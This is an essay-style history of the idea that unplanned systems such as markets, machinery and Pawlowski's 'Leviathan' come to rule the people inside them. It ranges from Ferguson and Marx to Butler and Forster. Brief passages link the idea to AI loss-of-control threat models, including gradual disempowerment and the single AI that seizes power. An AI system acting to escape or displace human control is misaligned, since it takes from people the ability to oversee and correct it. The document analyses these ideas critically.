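# Systems nobody designed to rule: the idea that markets, machines and institutions can come to govern the people inside them

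## What the idea claims and how to test it

A system that coordinates large numbers of people, such as a market, a state or an industry, may come to serve ends that none of them chose, and may then constrain the people who keep it running. Versions of this idea appear in eighteenth-century writing on economic order, in the fiction and biology of the early twentieth century, in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals) and in the philosophy of technology. In the 2020s, researchers on artificial intelligence revived it to argue that people could lose control of economies and governments without any machine rebelling. Sceptics answer that "the system" is only a name for many separate human choices, and that people have often changed such arrangements once they decided to.

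### Consultants who could not switch off

In the late 2000s, consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) checked their email almost every waking hour. Leslie Perlow of Harvard Business School studied them for several years. *Making Time Off Predictable* (Perlow and Porter, 2009) also reports a survey of 1,000 consultants, bankers, lawyers and other professionals. Of these, 94% worked at least 50 hours a week, and most spent another 20 to 25 hours watching their BlackBerrys outside the office.

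Nobody at BCG ordered consultants to be constantly connected, and no board meeting weighed whether it would help profits or morale. In *If You Don't Choose Your Work Habits, Your Habits Will Choose You*, Newport retells Perlow's account of how the habit grew. A consultant checks her email late one evening because a client is in a distant time zone. While she is online, she answers a few colleagues. They notice, start to expect an answer before morning, and send more urgent messages after hours. She stays online longer to keep up, and after some rounds of this they expect a reply within the hour. Perlow calls this process the "cycle of responsiveness".

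A consultant who disliked the habit could not easily drop it alone. One consultant told Perlow and Porter that a firm choosing whom to promote would surely prefer the colleague who appeared to be working harder. Competition between firms added to the pressure. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, consultants reasoned that if they did not do everything they could for a client, a competitor would.

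Perlow and Porter then had whole teams switch off together. Each member of one team took a full day off every week, and each member of another stopped work at six on one fixed evening a week. Ten more teams then tried the free evening. The consultants resisted at first, but five months later everyone on the trial teams and 76% of the rest of the office wanted their next project to be on such a team. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the average week on the first team with a free evening fell from 64.5 hours to 57.7. Harvard Gazette's *When the smartphone’s turned off* (2012) reported that more than 1,000 BCG teams had repeated the experiment by then. The experimenters were reporting on their own scheme and had picked the first two teams, and wanting a place on one such team is not quite the same as wanting a rule that binds everybody. Even so, the trials make it likely that many people were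 keeping up a practice they would gladly have dropped if the others had too.

The idea extends this pattern from one firm to whole economies and societies, and makes it stronger. A coordinating system is any arrangement that makes the actions of many people or machines fit together, such as a market, a state, a firm, or a network of AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions with little step-by-step human direction). Its human participants are the people whose work, choices or attention keep it running. The idea is that such a system can acquire a direction of its own without anyone intending it, and that the participants then have to serve it.

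### The four conditions

A full instance of the idea has to meet four conditions: the system is unintended, coordinated, goal-directed, and subordinates its human participants.

A system is unintended when nobody designed it to do what it now does. The BCG habit qualifies, but a written company rule that staff must answer within an hour does not. This condition rests on emergence, in which a whole behaves in a way that none of its parts was made or told to produce. Philosophers use the word in a strong and a weak sense, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* explains. Strongly emergent behaviour could not be deduced even in principle from complete knowledge of the parts, while weakly emergent behaviour is only unexpected, like a traffic jam or the turning of a flock of birds. The idea needs only the weak sense, since anyone who traces the email cycle step by step can see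 how it came about.

Coordination requires people to adjust to what others do. The farmers, millers, bakers and shoppers who together keep a city supplied with bread are coordinated because they adjust to each other, mostly through orders and prices. When everyone in a square puts up an umbrella as rain starts, they aren't coordinating, because nobody's action depends on anyone else's.

Goal-directedness is harder to judge. A goal-directed system keeps moving towards some outcome and changes its behaviour when something pushes it off course. *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes the goal as a stable end state, which the system maintains by cancelling out disturbances. A traffic jam is not goal-directed in this sense. It may last for hours, but if the police divert half the cars, nothing in the jam brings them back.

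Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a rough test for living things: move one to a random place in its normal surroundings and see whether it can keep itself going and reproduce. A human gene cannot, and neither can most organs unless a surgeon reconnects them. A honeybee colony can, and commercial beekeepers routinely move whole hives. Passing makes something only a candidate for having goals, and they confine the test to biology. If it were applied to offices anyway, the BCG habit would do badly, because it would presumably die out in a workplace where nobody expected evening replies. The habit did have some staying power, since Knowledge at Wharton notes that even close-knit teams could slip back into business as usual. But *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* lists two classical criteria, persistence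 under disturbance and adaptation of the system's own actions, and a relapse is evidence of persistence at most.

Subordination means that people must help maintain a system even against their own interests, because they would lose too much by leaving or changing it. A weekend chess league may coordinate hundreds of players, but it doesn't subordinate them, because a player who tires of it can quit and lose only a hobby. Junior lawyers in large American firms come closer to subordination. In Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners’ Paydays Soar*, associates (lawyers who are not yet partners) report billing more than 40 hours a week in every quarter but one since 2021. More of them are now looking for smaller firms with lower billing targets, even at lower pay, but they are finding fewer such firms than they expected.

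Irving, a Los Angeles lawyer whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year, offered another reading of the lawyers' case in ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*. He argued that most recruits want top pay and absorbing work, and that cutting the requirement for everyone would not work. On his account, people knowingly accept long hours in return. How hard they work cannot show whether he is right, because people who accept the hours willingly and people who are trapped behave alike. What they choose when the choice also binds their rivals is more telling, and the BCG trials came close to testing that.

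BCG meets these standards only in part. The habit was unintended and coordinated, but it is doubtful that it was directed at a goal. It did subordinate people, but weakly enough that a weekly meeting and the backing of senior partners loosened it within a few years.

### Goals without a mind

None of the four conditions requires the system to be conscious, so showing that a market has no inner life does not refute the idea. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without experiencing anything, and a honeybee colony can recover from a move whether or not the colony is conscious. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan points out in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* that the organism that forms out of human exchange in Gaston de Pawlowski's 1912 novel is unconscious.

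A more serious objection is that talk of goals may be mere shorthand. Bourrat and Barron distinguish between having a goal and acting as if one had it, and most biologists who write that a bacterium seeks food mean only the latter. Bourrat and Barron defend such language because it is brief and can suggest hypotheses, but warn that it can leave out critical details and lead to wrong conclusions. The warning applies with more force to firms and economies, where each participant already has goals and individual motives can usually explain what happens. Saying "the firm wanted its consultants online" adds nothing to the story of the late-night emails. To be worth using, a goal attributed to the whole should predict something that the members' separate motives do not. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses the formal version of this problem, which is when to treat a group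 of agents as a single agent.

### Three ideas it resembles

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels like a watch. He called it "an artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, which people make for their own protection. In chapter 17, he wrote that people accept "that restraint upon themselves" because they foresee that it will preserve them and get them out of a condition of war. Hobbes's state coordinates and constrains its subjects, but it fails the first condition because its makers intended it to protect them by restraining them.

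Designed systems can drift from their purpose, however. The political theorist David Runciman treats states and corporations as artificial persons in Hobbes's sense, without consciousness. He thinks they may yet prove our nemesis, according to *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), Engelsberg Ideas' review of his book *The Handover*. The idea applies to a designed system only to the extent that the system now behaves differently from how its makers intended. It does not cover a tax office that collects taxes. But if rival tax offices cut their rates year after year to attract firms, until none could pay for the services it was set up to fund, the idea could cover that rivalry, even though people designed every office.

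A conspiracy also needs intention, but hidden intention. If senior partners at BCG had secretly imposed the habit for their own profit, they could have lifted it at will. Yet the partner in charge of the first trial team grew nervous about telling her client, even though she supported the plan. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues more generally that strategies that are sensible for each party can do great damage overall "even in the absence of malicious intent", and that they can persist because anyone who deviates is promptly punished. People who gain a good deal from such an arrangement are likely to defend it, but their gain is not evidence that they planned it.

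The third neighbouring idea is the single AI that seizes power, which is familiar from fiction and some accounts of AI risk. That AI has an aim and a plan, and people could in principle identify the machine and try to switch it off. The idea in this report requires no such agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a delivery driver who has full control of the vehicle but pursues aims other than the company's, so the company loses control of its deliveries. The example fits only partly, because the driver has a deviant aim. In the purest case, every person and machine does its assigned job, and the combined result is still one that nobody wanted and nobody can easily stop.

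### Feedback, selection and dependence

Later authors explain how such a result could come about, and last, by appeal to three processes.

Feedback occurs when the outcome of a process changes its next round. Amplifying feedback enlarges a change, as when the consultant replies faster and her colleagues come to expect faster replies. Correcting feedback shrinks a deviation, as when a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room. Only correcting feedback gives a system something like a goal. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* links goal-directedness to reaching the same result under a variety of circumstances, which an avalanche doesn't do, even though it amplifies itself all the way down a slope. Evidence that a system's growth is accelerating therefore doesn't show that the system is heading toward a particular result.

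Selection among competitors requires that they differ, that the differences affect which of them last, and that the survivors' practices continue. Nobody has to understand why a practice won. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found a version of this selection in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each of them loses if the firm promotes someone who will not work hard. Since they cannot see a person's appetite for work, they go by billed hours. Associates who know this bill more hours than they would like, which raises the number that counts as a sign of commitment. Eventually everyone works too long, and nobody gains by cutting back alone. This is a competitive trap, in which all competitors must do what they would rather not do, because those who refuse lose out. Game theorists represent it as a table of payoffs. Many professional firms intensify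 the contest with an up-or-out rule, under which an associate either becomes a partner or leaves.

People can also believe in a trap that does not exist or is weaker than they think. BCG's consultants assumed that clients would punish any team that switched off from work. Knowledge at Wharton reports that clients of the teams that tried it were about as satisfied as other clients, and often more so. An argument that competition traps people should therefore include evidence that those who hold back actually lose.

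Dependence grows as participants give up the means of living without the system. Moynihan's examples come from biology. Mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live alone. Worker ants have lost the wings and the fertility of their solitary ancestors. A human parallel would be a town that buys all its food from supermarkets and gradually loses its market gardens, its small wholesalers and the people who knew how to store a harvest. Going back is then much harder than staying out would have been. The parallel is loose, because evolution changed the ant's body, whereas people can relearn a skill or reopen a shop if they have the time and the money. For people, dependence is a matter of degree, so anyone whose argument relies on it has to show how hard leaving has become and for whom.

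### Likeness and influence

Authors who never read one another have described systems of this sort in similar words, so a shared metaphor does not show that one writer influenced another. Writers who live among telegraph cables, factories and anthills may arrive at the same metaphor independently. Moynihan's essay contains a useful analogy from biology. Several separate lineages of crustaceans have evolved a crab-like shape, so two crabs that look alike may not be closely related.

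Showing influence requires a citation, a letter, or a borrowed phrase with a known source. Moynihan has such evidence for some of the thinkers he discusses. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky acknowledged the earlier theories that inspired his own, and the American philosopher Oliver Reiser took phrases from a psychotherapist with whom he corresponded. Without such evidence, a resemblance between two books shows only that the idea was available to both authors. Repetition doesn't make an idea true, either. James Dwight Dana, the nineteenth-century geologist who studied those crabs, concluded from them that all animal life was evolving towards bigger heads and brains. Other geologists adopted the theory and built on it for decades, although Darwin had dismissed it as "madness".

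## Markets, capital and evolving machines, 1767–1909

### Ferguson and Smith on unplanned order

Two Scottish writers of the eighteenth century, Adam Ferguson and Adam Smith, described social orders that nobody had planned. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), Ferguson argued against crediting a nation's institutions to a wise founder, such as Romulus at Rome or Lycurgus at Sparta. He thought that people respond to the immediate problems they face, and that their separate responses add up to laws and governments none of them foresaw. He called such institutions "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson wrote that the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not know he was laying the foundation of civil law, and that the first man to follow a leader did not know he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination,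 which arrogant men would later use to claim his service.

Ferguson explained manufacturing in the same way. An employer finds that dividing his workmen's tasks more finely lowers his costs and raises his profits, so he keeps dividing them. Over generations, such steps produce an economy too complicated for anyone to have designed, or to understand fully even once it exists. Ferguson thought manufacturing prospers most where workers think least and the workshop resembles "an engine, the parts of which are men".

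Ferguson valued the wealth that this produced, but he also wrote that in every commercial state the rise of a few must depress the many. He warned that if every class came to think only of gain, they would become a nation of helots, the serfs of ancient Sparta. *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* recounts how the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek shortened Ferguson's phrase about action and design and applied it to unplanned orders that benefit people. In the original sentence, Ferguson did not say whether the result is good.

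In "Of Restraints upon the Importation from Foreign Countries", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith considers a merchant deciding where to put his capital. The merchant prefers domestic industry because he feels his money is safer there, and he picks the most valuable line of production because he wants the largest gain. Smith argues that both choices raise the nation's income. The merchant neither intends to promote the public interest nor knows how much he is promoting it, but he is led to do so, in Smith's image, by an "invisible hand". Smith hedges the claim, writing that the merchant "frequently" serves society better this way than when he means to serve it. He was also arguing against import restrictions, not against government in general.

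Elsewhere in the book, Smith described a process that is almost goal-directed in the limited way a thermostat is. When a good is scarce, its price rises above what it costs to bring to market. The extra profit attracts producers, supply grows, and the price falls back. Smith called the level to which prices keep returning the "natural price". A market for bread or cloth therefore corrects disturbances without any trader needing to aim at the natural price. But thousands of prices can each settle in this way without the economy as a whole having a goal.

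The market that Ferguson and Smith describe meets two of the four conditions, since it is unintended and coordinated, but it is goal-directed only within single trades. They are less definite about the fourth condition, subordination. Ferguson warned of a nation of helots, and Smith wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind. But Smith also wanted the state to support schooling for such workers, so he assumed that a government could still repair what the market damaged.

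Smith's confidence may have rested partly on religion. Denis, in *The Invisible Hand of God in Adam Smith*, reads the hand as God's and finds a "profoundly medieval outlook" in Smith's writings. On this reading, people don't intend the order they create, but a benevolent God does, and has arranged for their selfishness to turn out well. Without such a designer, nothing guarantees a good result, and people can as easily create a harmful order by accident.

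Smith accused Ferguson of taking his ideas without acknowledgement, according to the clergyman Alexander Carlyle, who knew both men (Kay, 2019, *Adam Smith and the Pin Factory*). Ferguson denied it, but admitted to drawing on a French author whom Smith had read before him. Kay thinks the quarrel concerned the division of labour. If so, their accounts of it may be similar partly because they drew on the same source.

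### Marx on machinery and capital

Ferguson's influence on Karl Marx is documented in *Capital* (1867), where Marx quoted his line about the workshop as an engine made of men. Marx had already worked out his own version of the idea in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857–58 that he never published. He wrote the relevant pages in February 1858. They are known as the "Fragment on Machines", a title that, according to *Marx against Marx*, comes from a 1964 Italian translation.

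Marx's argument starts once an employer, like Ferguson's, has divided a craft into small tasks. Workers do increasingly mechanical tasks until, Marx wrote, "a mechanism can step into their places". In a woollen mill, for example, the tools that beaters, combers and spinners once held become parts of specialised machines, each of which passes its product to the next. Marx called only such a chain a real machinery system. In the *Grundrisse*, he describes the complete form as an "automatic system of machinery" with a single source of motion, in which workers are merely the "conscious linkages" who watch, feed and repair it. The skill that used to make a weaver hard to replace is now built into equipment that someone else owns, so his own skill is worth less. Marx said this was why workers fought against machinery.

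Marx wrote that the machinery, rather than the workers, now held the work together, and that it confronted each worker as a "mighty organism" and a power that rules labour. He identified that power as capital, so in his account the same looms would not have the same hold on weavers who owned the mill. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces part of the argument to the socialist William Thompson, in whose work Marx found the idea that knowledge can become a power hostile to workers once machines separate it from them. But Marx also expected the growth of shared social knowledge to weaken capitalism in the long run.

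*Capital* adds an account of what drives the system. A weaver who sells linen to buy a Bible ends with something he wants to use, and the exchange is over. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, commodity to money to commodity. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 follows a different circuit, M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus a gain. He begins and ends with money, so his only reason to trade is to end with more. He has the same reason to trade again with the £110, so the circuit has no built-in end, which is what Marx meant by value expanding for its own sake.

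An individual merchant can stop reinvesting his profit and buy a house, but Marx argued that competition makes this risky, because an owner who spends his profit falls behind rivals who buy better machines and sell more cheaply. He cited 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, that asked in 1863 for a law to limit children's work because they did not believe any voluntary agreement between manufacturers would hold. This was the same kind of competitive trap as the one in law firms, with worse consequences.

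Of the accounts discussed so far, Marx's comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Nobody designed capitalism as a whole, prices and competition coordinate it, and workers who own no mill must sell their labour to live. Whether it has a goal is more open to dispute, because each owner wants profit anyway and "capital" may only be a name for their combined wishes. But on Marx's account, accumulation should continue even where owners would be content with less, because contented owners lose their markets to others. Their wishes alone would not explain this. The prediction is weaker where there is less competition, and a firm with a secure monopoly can stay the same size for decades.

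The potters' request is also evidence that the participants were not helpless. No owner could escape the trap alone, but together they could describe it and ask for a rule that bound them all. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864.

### Spencer's social organism

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society to a living body more systematically and drew the opposite political lesson. In "The Social Organism" (1860), an essay for the *Westminster Review*, he listed four ways societies resemble organisms: they grow from small beginnings, they become more complex as they grow, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives its members. He likened railways to blood vessels and telegraph wires to nerves. Like Ferguson, he insisted that societies grow and that nobody makes them. He wrote that English industry had taken shape without guidance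 from legislators, and partly in spite of them.

Spencer then listed the differences. Societies have no fixed outward form, their members are not physically joined, and the members can move about. He regarded these as matters of degree, but thought a fourth difference was more serious. In an animal, feeling is concentrated in a special tissue, whereas in a society every member feels and the whole does not. It makes sense for the parts of an animal to serve the whole, because the whole can be happy or miserable. Since a society can be neither, Spencer concluded that it exists for the benefit of its members, and that nobody may sacrifice their welfare to a supposed good of the state.

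Anyone who calls society an organism needs an exception like this. A surgeon who amputates a foot to save a patient does the foot no wrong. If a nation were an organism in the same sense, its government could sacrifice citizens to save it without wronging them. Spencer kept the comparison with biological growth and mutual dependence but ruled out that conclusion.

But the exception settles only whose welfare counts. A society could lack all feeling and still work in a way that harms its members. Spencer's conclusion that society exists for its members is a claim about what it ought to do. He did not show that an unplanned society would do this, but trusted that it generally would if legislators left it alone. His social organism meets two of the four conditions, since it is unintended and coordinated, and its growth and self-maintenance at least suggest a third, direction. He rejected the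 fourth, subordination, on moral grounds, but that does not show that it never happens.

The biologist T. H. Huxley made a different objection in "Administrative Nihilism" (1871). He argued that if society really resembles a body, the comparison favours strong government, because the brain rules the other organs without their consent. Spencer answered that digestion and circulation largely run themselves. The same anatomy could support both arguments, which is a good reason not to base a theory of government on it.

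### Butler's breeding machines

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote a newspaper dialogue explaining the theory, and Charles Darwin liked it enough to send it to an English editor. In 1863, Butler applied the theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch signed "Cellarius". He expanded the letter into "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator visits a country that destroyed its machines centuries earlier and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so.

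The argument begins with variation and selection. Butler proposed that all machines descend from the lever. Machines vary, and people keep and copy the useful ones, much as natural selection preserves some animals over others. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines have also changed far faster than any animal has. The treatise expresses fear of the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not of any existing machine.

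The treatise argues that machines can reproduce, and that people are part of their reproductive system. Red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system; the bee is part of it. A critic might object that machines do not produce their own kind, since the machine that makes thimbles is not itself a thimble. The treatise replies that a steam engine is more like a city than a single animal. Each of its parts comes from a specialised machine that makes only that part, much as a few members of an ant colony do the breeding for all.

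Competition explains why people go on serving as the bees. Machines cannot fight one another, so people do the struggling for them. Anyone who uses inferior machines, or fails to replace old ones with better, falls behind his rivals and suffers. This is the same trap Marx described, put in terms of natural history. The treatise also answers the objection that a driver can stop his engine whenever he pleases. He can, but he chooses to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line, because he needs the food and warmth that his wages buy.

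The treatise's last argument is that people depend on machines. Without any machines, or any knowledge of how to make them, the human race would be extinct in six weeks apart from a few miserable survivors. If people suddenly gave up only steam, they would be worse off than before they had it, because the population has grown by relying on it. The effect would be as if the number of people had doubled with no more food to feed them. Giving up machines would therefore do more harm each year that people wait. The treatise predicts that they will wait, because the change is gradual and most people accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price.

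In the letter of 1863, Butler therefore called for an immediate war to the death against every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This makes his thesis impossible to refute, since readiness to destroy the machines and refusal to do so would both confirm the danger. The treatise in *Erewhon* proposes destroying only the inventions of the last 300 years. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years after a long argument over a washerwoman's mangle. A civil war over the machines is said to have killed half the population.

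Butler made the opposing case himself. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), which his editor reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he argued that machines are extra limbs, and that it is a mistake to treat them as animals and expect them to triumph. A second writer in *Erewhon* gives the same reply, describing man as a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, and a railway train is a giant's foot that 500 people can own at once. On this view, machines make people more capable rather than competing with them. The writer worries instead that machines will protect the weak from competition until human bodies decay, and he notes that the rich have many more of these limbs than the poor.

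That last remark weakens his own side of the argument. A railway is less like a limb than a spade is, because the stoker it employs cannot set it aside, and it extends the reach of its owners and passengers more than his.

Readers have never agreed on how far Butler was joking. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* presents the letter as an early warning about intelligent machines, and repeats the view that it inspired the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against machines in the *Dune* novels. It describes the successors Butler foresaw as hostile, but he predicted that they would treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, and the joke depends partly on that. He also regretted that two steam engines would not be able to produce offspring for some time. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took its chapters on machines for mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this in the preface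 to the second edition, and hinted that his target was a different book, one guilty of the "specious misuse of analogy". He told Darwin privately in 1872 that he had developed the idea for fun and had in mind *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

So Butler offered the argument as an example of bad reasoning. It would be wrong to cite him as a prophet who feared machines, although later critics of technology, including Lewis Mumford, took him more seriously than that. The argument can still be judged apart from his intention, and some parts are better than others. The analogy with breeding is weak. Farmers select, breed and live off cattle, and nobody concludes that cattle are in charge. Butler himself observed in 1863 that people and machines depend on each other. He wrote that machines without people would be at least as badly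 off as the British would be if all their animals died and they were cut off from foreign countries. Mutual dependence alone does not show which side is in control. The passages on competition and on the increasing harm people would suffer by giving up machines do not need the analogy, and would hold even if machines were completely lifeless.

By the four conditions, Butler's machinery is unintended as a whole, although people design each machine. Its coordination comes from the people who build, buy and tend it. He vividly illustrated subordination with the driver, the stoker and the coal miners. He gave poor evidence that machinery has a goal. A steam engine's governor corrects its speed, but he described nothing that would correct the course of machinery in general if people began to want something else from it.

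### Forster's forgotten machine

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is set long after the point when, according to Butler's treatise, people should have acted. People live underground, each alone in a small room, and a worldwide system called the Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, is content there. Her son Kuno finds his own way to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair system, the Mending Apparatus, drags him back. The authorities threaten him with "Homelessness", expulsion to the surface, which is believed to be fatal.

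In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), no one understands the Machine as a whole. The engineers who did are dead. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and the better someone knows his own duties, the less he knows of his neighbour's. Adam Ferguson had made a similar observation about commercial nations and thought them no less prosperous for it. But his tradesmen could notice a shortage and respond without understanding the economy, while Forster's characters can only complain to a committee. They protest when the music develops a fault and the bathwater begins to smell, then get used to both. Eventually the Mending Apparatus breaks down and nobody knows how to repair it, so the Machine stops and the people who depend on it die.

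Kuno tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so, and that they are now only blood corpuscles in its arteries. By the four conditions, the Machine began as a designed system and became partly unintended, as its makers' purposes gave way to routines that nobody could revise. It coordinates everyone, and subordination is almost complete, since leaving means death. It is goal-directed for as long as the Mending Apparatus works, because repairs return it to its usual state after a disturbance. Unlike capital in Marx, it is not directed toward growth, and it has no competitors, so its power over people rests entirely on their dependence and lost knowledge.

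The story is fiction and is not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how a weak system can still hold people who depend on it. The Machine is failing throughout the last part of the story, yet its inhabitants are no freer, because they have lost the skills to live without it.

Forster is one of the few writers in this section who named his sources. He said that the story was a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's earlier utopias, and in a 1944 essay he chose *Erewhon* as a book that had influenced him. Butler therefore probably influenced the story, though Forster did not say that it came from the machine chapters. In both works, people built the thing that came to rule them, a premise that Gaston de Pawlowski dropped three years after Forster's story.

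## Pawlowski's Leviathan, 1912

Gaston de Pawlowski (1874–1933), a French journalist with a doctorate in law, imagined a collective organism that rules people although nobody built it. He called it the Leviathan and devoted an era to it in his novel *Voyage au pays de la quatrième dimension* (1912), or "Journey to the Land of the Fourth Dimension". It forms out of human exchange and takes over the world before anyone notices.

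### A novel written in pieces

Pawlowski was editor-in-chief of the Paris daily *Comoedia* and a critic of books and plays, according to the French national library (BnF) record *Gaston de Pawlowski (1874-1933)*. In 1897, he published a work on the definition of the state. Much of his other early writing was comic, and SF Encyclopedia's *de Pawlowski, Gaston* mentions his many spoof accounts of impossible inventions.

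The novel took Pawlowski 17 years. He recalled in 1923 that it had been in "perpetual motion" since early 1895, when he wrote a first story about exploring time. He published fragments as ideas came to him, then reworked, cut and completed them. SIDE's *Le Temps inversé*, a bookseller's page for a reissue of his time-travel stories, quotes this recollection. *Comoedia* published the novel in 1911, and it came out as a 324-page book the next year.

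An enlarged edition followed in 1923, with a new preface in which Pawlowski tried to come to terms with Einstein's physics. SF Encyclopedia finds this version darker than the first, almost certainly because of the First World War. Brian Stableford's English translation appeared in 2009. SF Encyclopedia lists it as a translation of the 1923 text, but the publisher's contents list dates the original to 1912.

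The novel is a future history whose episodes jump from one era to another. Black Coat Press' page for the translation, *Journey to the Land of the Fourth Dimension*, lists the main eras in order: the Leviathan, then the Scientific Tyranny, when the "Savants" rule supreme, and finally the Age of the Golden Eagle, an idealist renaissance in which everyone becomes familiar with the fourth dimension. The Leviathan must therefore have lost its power by the time of the Savants, who are identifiable people and know that they are in charge.

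### How the Leviathan forms

In Moynihan's retelling, the process begins with people who cooperate for human ends and make machines to help them. Flows of exchange spread until they span the planet. Eventually people seem to exist to feed and fuel the machines, and their combined effort serves only to maintain a larger organism, part living and part mechanical. This organism takes the "sovereignty of the world" from humanity. Pawlowski describes it as "superior to humans and enveloping them like the cells of a gigantic body". Nobody decides on these changes, and they happen too gradually for anyone to notice.

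Moynihan dates this vision to 1912 but does not say which edition he is quoting. The Leviathan in the first edition may have been less grim than the one in the 1923 edition.

A railway can illustrate how means and ends might change places, although the example is not Pawlowski's. A town builds a line to bring in food and coal. Before long, some of its people are digging coal for the engines, others are making rails, and others are growing food for the miners and railwaymen. This work does not show that the town exists for the sake of the railway, because the line still brings in food and every economy employs many people in making things that nobody eats or wears. To show that the ends had changed, one would have to find people maintaining the line after it had stopped bringing them anything they wanted, or trying to cut it back and failing.

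Moynihan calls the Leviathan a "planetary cuckoo". A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the hosts feed the chick as if it were their own. The comparison explains how ordinary, well-meant work can serve something else, and why the thing it serves needs no plan. It does not explain where the Leviathan came from. Cuckoos are good at exploiting other birds because, over many generations, the chicks that got more food left more descendants. There is only one Leviathan, and it has no offspring, so selection could not have adapted it to exploit people. Selection could have acted on smaller things inside it, such as firms or types of machine, but then the explanation would be competition among those smaller things.

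### No mind and no definite body

Pawlowski describes the organism as "unconscious". For Moynihan, the outcome is perverse because people lose control of the world to something that experiences nothing. A tyrant who starves his subjects to build a palace at least enjoys the palace. Someone who believed in a higher collective mind could argue that its richer life was worth the sacrifice of individual freedom, and in 1930 the playwright Lionel Britton openly welcomed such a future. Nobody can defend the Leviathan this way, because it has no inner life.

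Pawlowski's story shares Herbert Spencer's premise that a society feels nothing as a whole, but in the story the members serve the whole anyway. If Spencer was right that only the members' welfare counts, what they give up for the Leviathan benefits no one.

Moynihan's word "vegetative" describes the Leviathan better than "hive mind", a comparison made by both Moynihan and SF Encyclopedia, because "hive mind" can suggest thought. A plant needs water without wanting it, and the Leviathan could need coal and labour in the same limited sense. Nobody can negotiate with such an organism. A king may grant a petition or fear a revolt, but an unconscious organism can do neither, so any change has to come from the people inside it.

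The Leviathan is hard to attack because it has no definite body. Butler's Erewhonians could smash their machines, and Forster's Machine could break down, but the Leviathan has no central engine. It consists of work, trade and machinery all over the planet, and presumably no single part is indispensable.

The same feature makes it hard to show that such a thing exists. Bourrat and Barron's test of moving a living thing elsewhere cannot work on something that already covers the planet. It is also unclear where the organism would end. A factory worker presumably belongs to it, but a farmer who eats most of what he grows and sells a few eggs is a harder case. If everything people do is treated as part of the Leviathan, no observation could be evidence against its existence.

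Léonard Sarluis, the Dutch artist who illustrated the 1923 edition, gave the Leviathan a body anyway, drawing it as a coiling serpent that recalls the biblical sea monster it is named after. Thomas Hobbes had used the same name for the state, and Pawlowski, a doctor of law who had written about the state, probably knew that. If he meant the allusion, he reversed Hobbes's idea that people create the state by agreement, because the people in his book never agree to anything.

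### Old parts in a new combination

On Moynihan's account, the Leviathan fully meets the first two of the four conditions, because it is unintended at every stage and worldwide exchange coordinates it. Moynihan also describes it as subordinating people. The evidence that it is goal-directed is weaker. All human effort ends up serving its upkeep, but Moynihan reports nothing in it that would correct its course after a disturbance. Pawlowski could imagine such a device. According to SIDE, the vehicles in his time-travel stories have a steering compass that holds its direction and corrects itself after the traveller sets it once.

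Most of the ideas behind the Leviathan were already familiar. Ferguson and Smith had described orders that nobody planned, Spencer had compared society to a body, and Butler had imagined people tending machines that would one day supplant them. Pawlowski combined these ideas and left nobody in charge. Marx's owners of capital grow rich from the system that drives them, and Forster's Machine was built deliberately by people. In the Leviathan, people and machines are both parts of the whole, and Moynihan mentions no group that profits from it.

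This makes it an unusually pure example of the idea, but a less realistic picture of an economy. In real economies, some people do gain, and they use their wealth and influence to keep things as they are. A theory that leaves them out needs another explanation for why the arrangement lasts.

Forster published "The Machine Stops" in 1909, before Pawlowski's novel appeared in 1912, but Pawlowski had been writing and revising the novel since 1895 and may have thought of the Leviathan first. The resemblance between the two works is not evidence that either man had read the other, or that Pawlowski knew Butler's work.

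### What would make people obey

Pawlowski's Leviathan has an interest in its own upkeep but no evident means of enforcing it. In Moynihan's summary, the organism subordinates its parts "silently", and there is no mention of a penalty for those who stop cooperating. If the people of one city decided to spend half as much time looking after the machines and more time on themselves, they would be penalized in earlier accounts. Marx's manufacturers would lose their customers, Butler's engine driver his wages, and Forster's rebels their place underground.

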